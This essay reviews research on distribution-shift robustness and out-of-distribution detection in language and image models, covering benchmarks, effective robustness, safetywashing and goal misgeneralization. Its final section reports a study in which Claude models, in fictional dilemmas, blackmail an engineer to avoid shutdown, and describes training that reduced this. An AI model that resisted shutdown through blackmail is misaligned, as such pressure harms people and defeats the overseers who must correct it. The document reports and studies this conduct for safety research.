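Self-supervision has played a much bigger role in language models. BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller labeled dataset for one task. In the 2020 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that self-supervision might partly explain why these models are robust, and cited their own rotation results as support.

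They needed tests in which the task stays the same while the text changes. They made these from seven existing datasets, either by pairing two similar ones or by splitting one according to its source or subject:

| Task | Groups of text |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative movie review | SST-2 (short, by experts) and IMDb (long, by the public) |
| Positive or negative restaurant review | Yelp: American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food |
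| Star rating of a product review | Amazon: five kinds of clothing, music, and movies |
| Similarity of two sentences | STS-B: headlines, other news sentences, image captions, and video captions |
| Reading comprehension | ReCoRD: CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI: telephone calls, face-to-face talk, and letters |

A model trains on one group and is tested on another. The older models included a bag of words, which ignores word order, and LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time.

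The most striking example was sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on other image captions but only 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 94.2 on image captions and 94.3 on video captions.

A drop like this can reflect both the shift and a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. The published tables allow a fairer comparison because they also include models trained on the video captions. On the video-caption test set, the LSTM scores 85.9 after training on video captions and 38.3 after training on image captions, a loss of 47.6 points. RoBERTa scores 94.9 and 94.3, a loss of 0.6. RoBERTa's advantage is even larger in this comparison than in the original one.

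But these captions were also an easy case for RoBERTa. When it was trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences, its score fell from 91.3 to 75.5.

The same check undermines the reading comprehension result. Document QA, an older model, lost 9.3 points going from CNN to *Daily Mail* articles, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. But Document QA gained 6.2 points in the opposite direction, which suggests that the CNN questions are easier, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged the difference in difficulty. With the test set held fixed, Document QA loses only one or two points when trained on the other outlet's articles, about the same as BERT. RoBERTa is much more accurate on both outlets, but this dataset contains too little shift to show that it is more robust.

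Restaurant reviews were also a weak test, since even the LSTMs usually lost less than three points between cuisines. Movie reviews were a better test. An LSTM and the smaller version of BERT had nearly the same accuracy on IMDb (91.3% and 91.8%), but on SST-2 the LSTM fell to 79.9% and BERT only to 87.6%.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

The detection test used classifiers trained on SST-2 movie reviews. The unfamiliar texts came from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions, and low softmax confidence was treated as a sign that a text was unfamiliar.

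| Model | Mean false alarm rate | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The older models in the table performed close to chance, and the bag-of-words model was more confident on newsgroup posts than on movie reviews. BERT did far better, although it still flagged about a third of ordinary reviews as unfamiliar.

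RoBERTa had the best AUROC but a worse false alarm rate than either BERT model. It separated most of the unfamiliar text well but was too confident about a small part of it, especially image captions and sentences from a translation dataset. A model that is more robust to distribution shifts may therefore still be worse at detecting them, at least when the detector has to catch nearly all unfamiliar text.

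### Claims about model size and training data

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger language models are not necessarily more robust. They based this on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's scores on familiar and shifted data. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, and its gap was no smaller. Its actual score on the shifted data was often higher:

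| Training data → test data | Base: shifted score | Large: shifted score | Base: gap | Large: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 | 88.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CNN → *Daily Mail* | 46.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Image → video captions | 89.5 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Headlines → other news | 69.9 | 63.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |

BERT Large is clearly the better choice for *Daily Mail* articles, despite its wider gap. The smaller model would have been the better choice only in the last row. The data support the narrower conclusion that greater size raised scores on familiar and shifted text by similar amounts, with some exceptions.

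Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that more diverse pretraining data can improve robustness, because RoBERTa did better than BERT Large. RoBERTa learned from much more text, but its developers also trained it for longer, used larger batches and dropped one of BERT's two pretraining tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, since GloVe, an older method for representing words, used about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT used about 3 billion.

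### Pretrained models and noisy labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, replied directly to the 2020 paper. They took ten of the same models, flipped some of the positive and negative labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training sets, and measured how quickly accuracy changed. On their scale, where a higher score means more robust, LSTMs scored 245 and Transformers 110.

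On this scale, a model with mediocre accuracy can score well if its accuracy is stable. The best score went to a model that only averages word2vec representations. Its accuracy stayed close to 81% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

The accuracy figures are inconsistent. In a table of each model's maximum accuracy, RoBERTa gets 88.65% with 30% of labels flipped, and the best LSTM gets 82.93%. In another table, RoBERTa gets 69.75% with the same share flipped, while the LSTM's figure is unchanged. The difference may come from the choice of dataset, since Mishra and colleagues found that Transformers varied more between the two datasets.

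Their experiment also concerns errors in the training labels, not unfamiliar text at test time. It is a reasonable reason not to call pretrained Transformers robust in general, but it doesn't contradict the 2020 results on shifted text.

### Larger language models under shift

By 2023, some of the standard text shifts had become too easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on combinations of training and test data from recent publications. On 14 of these combinations, at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on shifted data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found that earlier studies often used shifts that were too easy, and assembled a harder benchmark of 20 datasets.

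Models could do well on the easy shifts without mastering their tasks. Gupta and colleagues used 53 kinds of simple check to test models that detect duplicate questions. The checks covered skills such as handling negation and synonyms. The models were more than 89% accurate on the standard test, yet none reached 95% on even half of the checks. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement leveled off, which partly supports the doubts about size raised in the 2020 paper.

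"Unfamiliar" data in these tests is unlike the fine-tuning data, but the model may have seen similar text during pretraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a language model can look robust for this reason and still fail when goals or hidden assumptions change. The problem already applied to RoBERTa, whose pretraining data included millions of news articles, and it is greater for models trained on much of the Internet.

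Large language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that small fine-tuned models did better on familiar data when they had enough of it, while large models with examples in the prompt did better on shifted data. The large models' advantage on shifted data may come from their pretraining rather than from prompting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both ways of teaching artificial languages to large models. Fine-tuning worked better on the language taught, but the two methods performed almost equally on languages increasingly different from it.

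Shifts among real users can be more damaging than the 2020 tests suggest. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real chatbot conversations from particular periods, places or groups of users. They then tested each model on prompts from a different period, place or group, and compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better answer.

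| Kind of shift | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 88% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate was 73% of head-to-head comparisons. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so this rate doesn't measure how much quality dropped. The result for time is mild partly because of the test's design, in which the opponent's training data covered both the earlier and later months.

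The measured size of a shift did not predict the harm well. By Seegmiller and Preum's main measure, prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. The 14-billion-parameter model also lost about as often as the 7-billion one. As with BERT, a larger model could still be useful. Each model competed against a matched copy of itself, so the larger one could have given better answers than the smaller one.

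Researchers have begun to detect unfamiliar data by examining a model's internal activity instead of relying on its confidence. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separate concepts. Unfamiliar prompts, including ones with small typos or attempts to bypass safety rules, activated more irrelevant concepts than ordinary prompts. The researchers used this effect to measure how unfamiliar a prompt was, and then to guide fine-tuning that made the models more robust.

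## Judging whether a gain is robustness and whether it is safety progress

A model can score higher on unfamiliar data because it has improved at its task overall. Researchers disagreed in 2020 about how to distinguish this general improvement from robustness, and later about whether gains in robustness count as progress on safety.

### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data. The other scores 90% and 76%, so it is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points to the shift instead of five.

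To make a fair comparison, they took 78 standard models, plotted accuracy on shifted data against ordinary accuracy, and fitted a curve. The curve $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)).$$

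Suppose models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted data, and models with 90% usually get 79%. The two imaginary models then have effective robustness of +7 and −3 points.

Effective robustness can be positive even when a training method has lowered a model's accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. On a test that uses neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5, so ordinary training would have given better results on the shifted frames.

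Most methods failed this stricter test. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts. But some of the best models gained only one or two points, and one trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness.

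### New datasets and DeepAugment

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Song and their colleagues disputed the claim that artificial tests and training methods reveal little about real shifts. They introduced four datasets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told annotators to leave such pictures out.
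- StreetView StoreFronts has photographs of 20 types of business, with the country, year and camera recorded.
- DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint and zoom of clothing photographs, and how much of each item is hidden.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs with natural blur.

They also introduced DeepAugment, which creates distorted training images. It passes each photograph through a neural network that outputs images, such as one designed for compression, while randomly altering the network's weights and internal signals. The result usually shows the same object with strange colors or textures. The classifier then trains on both the clean and distorted versions. DeepAugment works best with AugMix, an earlier method that randomly combines simple edits, such as moving the image or reducing its number of colors.

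| ResNet-50 training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut error on renditions by 10.7 points and left ordinary error almost unchanged, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. The gap between ordinary and rendition error is misleading as the only measure of robustness. Adversarial training, the worst model in the table, has the smallest gap, but only because its ordinary error more than tripled. It also got more renditions wrong than standard training did.

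Taori and colleagues also analyzed ImageNet-R and agreed that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness, at 11.2 points. Models trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points, which fits their argument. One adversarially trained model beat its standard counterpart on renditions by 5.7 points, so the poor result in the table doesn't apply to every form of adversarial training.

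The results for extra data are hard to interpret. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut a larger network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains many artworks, so renditions may already have been familiar to that network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a more controlled comparison, reduced error by only 1.1 points.

### Shifts that no method solved

The shop-front test gave much less encouraging results. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 2019 photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new photographs from the same source, 28.6% of those from an older camera, and 56.7% of those from France. With four other training methods, error in France ranged from 55.4% to 59.3%, in each case about double the error on new photographs from the original source. DeepAugment was slightly worse than standard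 training.

This is probably because French storefronts differ in architecture and design, while these methods mainly change textures and small details. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only data augmentation here because they could keep each version of the dataset for just 30 days, so the result doesn't show whether larger models or pretraining would have helped.

On clothing photographs, pretraining raised the average score under shift from 55.1 to 58.3 and the ordinary score from 77.6 to 80.8, a gain of 3.2 points in each. Taori and colleagues had warned about this pattern.

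On the other side, every method that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped with naturally blurry photographs. This is compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding that an average over many artificial corruptions was a poor predictor, because they allowed that a particular corruption might predict a particular natural shift. Artificial blur seems to be reasonable evidence about real blur, but it is weak evidence about French shop fronts. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they evaluated improved robustness consistently.

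### Robustness and detection as safety problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a research agenda with four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Alignment here means building models that pursue human values, and systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks. Song was not an author, though Steinhardt was.

OOD generalization falls under robustness in this scheme because rare events can cause the worst accidents. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and a self-driving car that misreads it could kill someone. The agenda includes creating tests that cause large drops in accuracy, some of them using situations that even people find difficult.

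OOD detection is part of monitoring. A detector can warn a human operator or switch a system to a safer mode, but operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Detectors could also catch new kinds of misuse, which malicious users have a reason to try. Monitoring also includes calibrating a model's confidence, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This helps people decide when to overrule the model.

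The joint paper *PixMix* cites this agenda when it groups five such properties together as "safety measures". Its method starts with a training photograph and mixes in other pictures up to four times, by adding or multiplying pixel values. The extra pictures are fractals, images that strongly activate parts of a neural network, or altered copies of the photograph. The correct label stays the same. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

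| Measure | Standard | Mixup | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 30.5% |
| Changed answers between similar images | 10.7% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Error under attack | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Calibration error | 31.2% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | 77.7% | 71.7% | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Mixup improved calibration but made detection worse, and Outlier Exposure did slightly worse than standard training on corrupted images. PixMix improved all five measures, and AugMix improved them by less. On CIFAR-10, PixMix again improved all five, but AugMix made detection worse. PixMix's gain on attacked images has little practical value, because the classifier still gets 92.9% of them wrong. The unfamiliar images used to test detection were noise, blobs, textures, house numbers and scenes, so the AUROC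 isn't evidence that PixMix helps with the closely related objects that make ImageNet-O hard.

On ImageNet, PixMix reduced error on renditions from 63.8% to 60.1% and error on ordinary images from 23.9% to 22.6%. Training on images redrawn in artistic styles reduced error on renditions further, to 58.5%, but raised error on ordinary images to 25.4%.

### Scores that rise with general capability

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), with Hendrycks as last author, measured how often this could happen.

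They first scored chat models on twelve capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and took this as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy instead. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

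| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| ANLI (text questions written to fool models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and other altered text) | 65.5% |
| Small pixel attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Three sets of prompts designed to bypass safety rules | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Brier score on ImageNet | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error on ImageNet | 15.2% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. They concluded that ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks helped create, may once have measured something distinct but is now largely indistinguishable from overall performance. The correlation comes from 63 adversarially trained classifiers, but Taori and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a broader set. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with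 at least eight on ImageNet-A.

The two calibration measures show how the choice of metric can create the problem. For a model's top answer, the Brier score can be split into two parts:

$$\text{average of }(p-c)^2 \;+\; \text{average of }p(1-p),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model always has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, and lower is better. RMS calibration error uses only the first part, so it rates them equally.

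A high correlation across models doesn't invalidate comparisons that hold the model fixed. For example, the Brier score can fairly compare two calibration methods on the same network. The DeepAugment result is defensible for a similar reason, because it compares versions of one network with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness includes this kind of control in its definition.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection researchers commonly hold the model fixed. They doubt that such norms last once a test becomes popular, because developers can raise their scores more easily by using a better model. Their analysis leaves out anomaly detection and has no results for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so it supports the objection for ImageNet-A but not for all of Song's work with Hendrycks.

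### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Accuracy tests have another limitation when a system takes actions. In an unfamiliar situation, such a system may act incompetently, or it may skillfully pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin, apparently because it had learned to go right.

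Skill can make such a failure worse. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing typically scores about zero in this game, and the one that followed the bad partner scored far lower.

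Better generalization could therefore increase the danger. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and separately estimates how desirable those results are. If the estimates are wrong, better predictions help it pursue the wrong result more effectively.

The 2021 safety agenda had already called for research on such "competent errors". Its example was a digital assistant that can book a flight but chooses the wrong destination.

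More varied training can also help. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Varied layouts alone had not prevented the failure, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Developers therefore need some idea of which coincidence might mislead the agent.

Tests need to make the same distinction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses game levels in which the intended goal and a likely substitute require different behavior, and scores agents on both goals. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the substitute suggest that the agent is still capable but has the wrong goal, whereas an accuracy test would record only the low score.

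OOD detection is another possible defense. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. This approach depends on the agent detecting that something has changed, and a moved coin may not register as unusual to an agent that has learned to ignore coins.

### Language models and alignment training

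*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Song and Hendrycks wrote with 17 others, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including OOD robustness. In one experiment, the models classified movie reviews as positive or negative after the reviews had been rewritten in unusual styles. In a biblical style, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 63.1%, and GPT-4's from 94.4% to 83.1%.

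Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about news from 2020 and early 2023. The models' training data covered the 2020 events but probably not the later ones, so a reliable model should answer the older questions and decline most of the newer ones.

| Result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, 2020 news | 15.9% | 14.7% |
| Declined to answer, 2023 news | 35.7% | 72.6% |
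| Correct out of all questions, 2023 news | 44.5% | 20.2% |
| Correct when it answered, 2023 news | 69.2% | 73.6% |

GPT-4 had lower overall accuracy, but it was better at recognizing what it didn't know. Adding an explicit "I don't know" option raised the rate at which it declined to answer to 89.0% for 2023 news. The option also raised the rate to 36.7% for 2020 news, making GPT-4 too cautious about events it should have known.

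Developers have since reported scores from this test. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports OOD robustness scores of 0.643, 0.706 and 0.747 for Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The scores rise with model size, as the safetywashing objection would predict, although three related models are weak evidence. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from another developer, scored only 0.644.

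More recent work has tested whether good behavior itself carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could misbehave to achieve a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

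Even the better result on this test was weak evidence of a general improvement, because training on similar cases did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. It also made the test less useful for finding problems. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the dilemmas as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the audits.

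Making the training conversations more varied also helped here. Adding descriptions of software tools slightly sped up improvement on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues describe their advice data as "out-of-distribution", but the term is common in machine learning, so its use doesn't show that their work builds on Song and Hendrycks's papers. Their problem resembles the one in CoinRun more closely than the one in ImageNet-R, because a model can know how to complete a task and still choose a harmful way to do it. Their tests cover a limited range of situations, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior in others.
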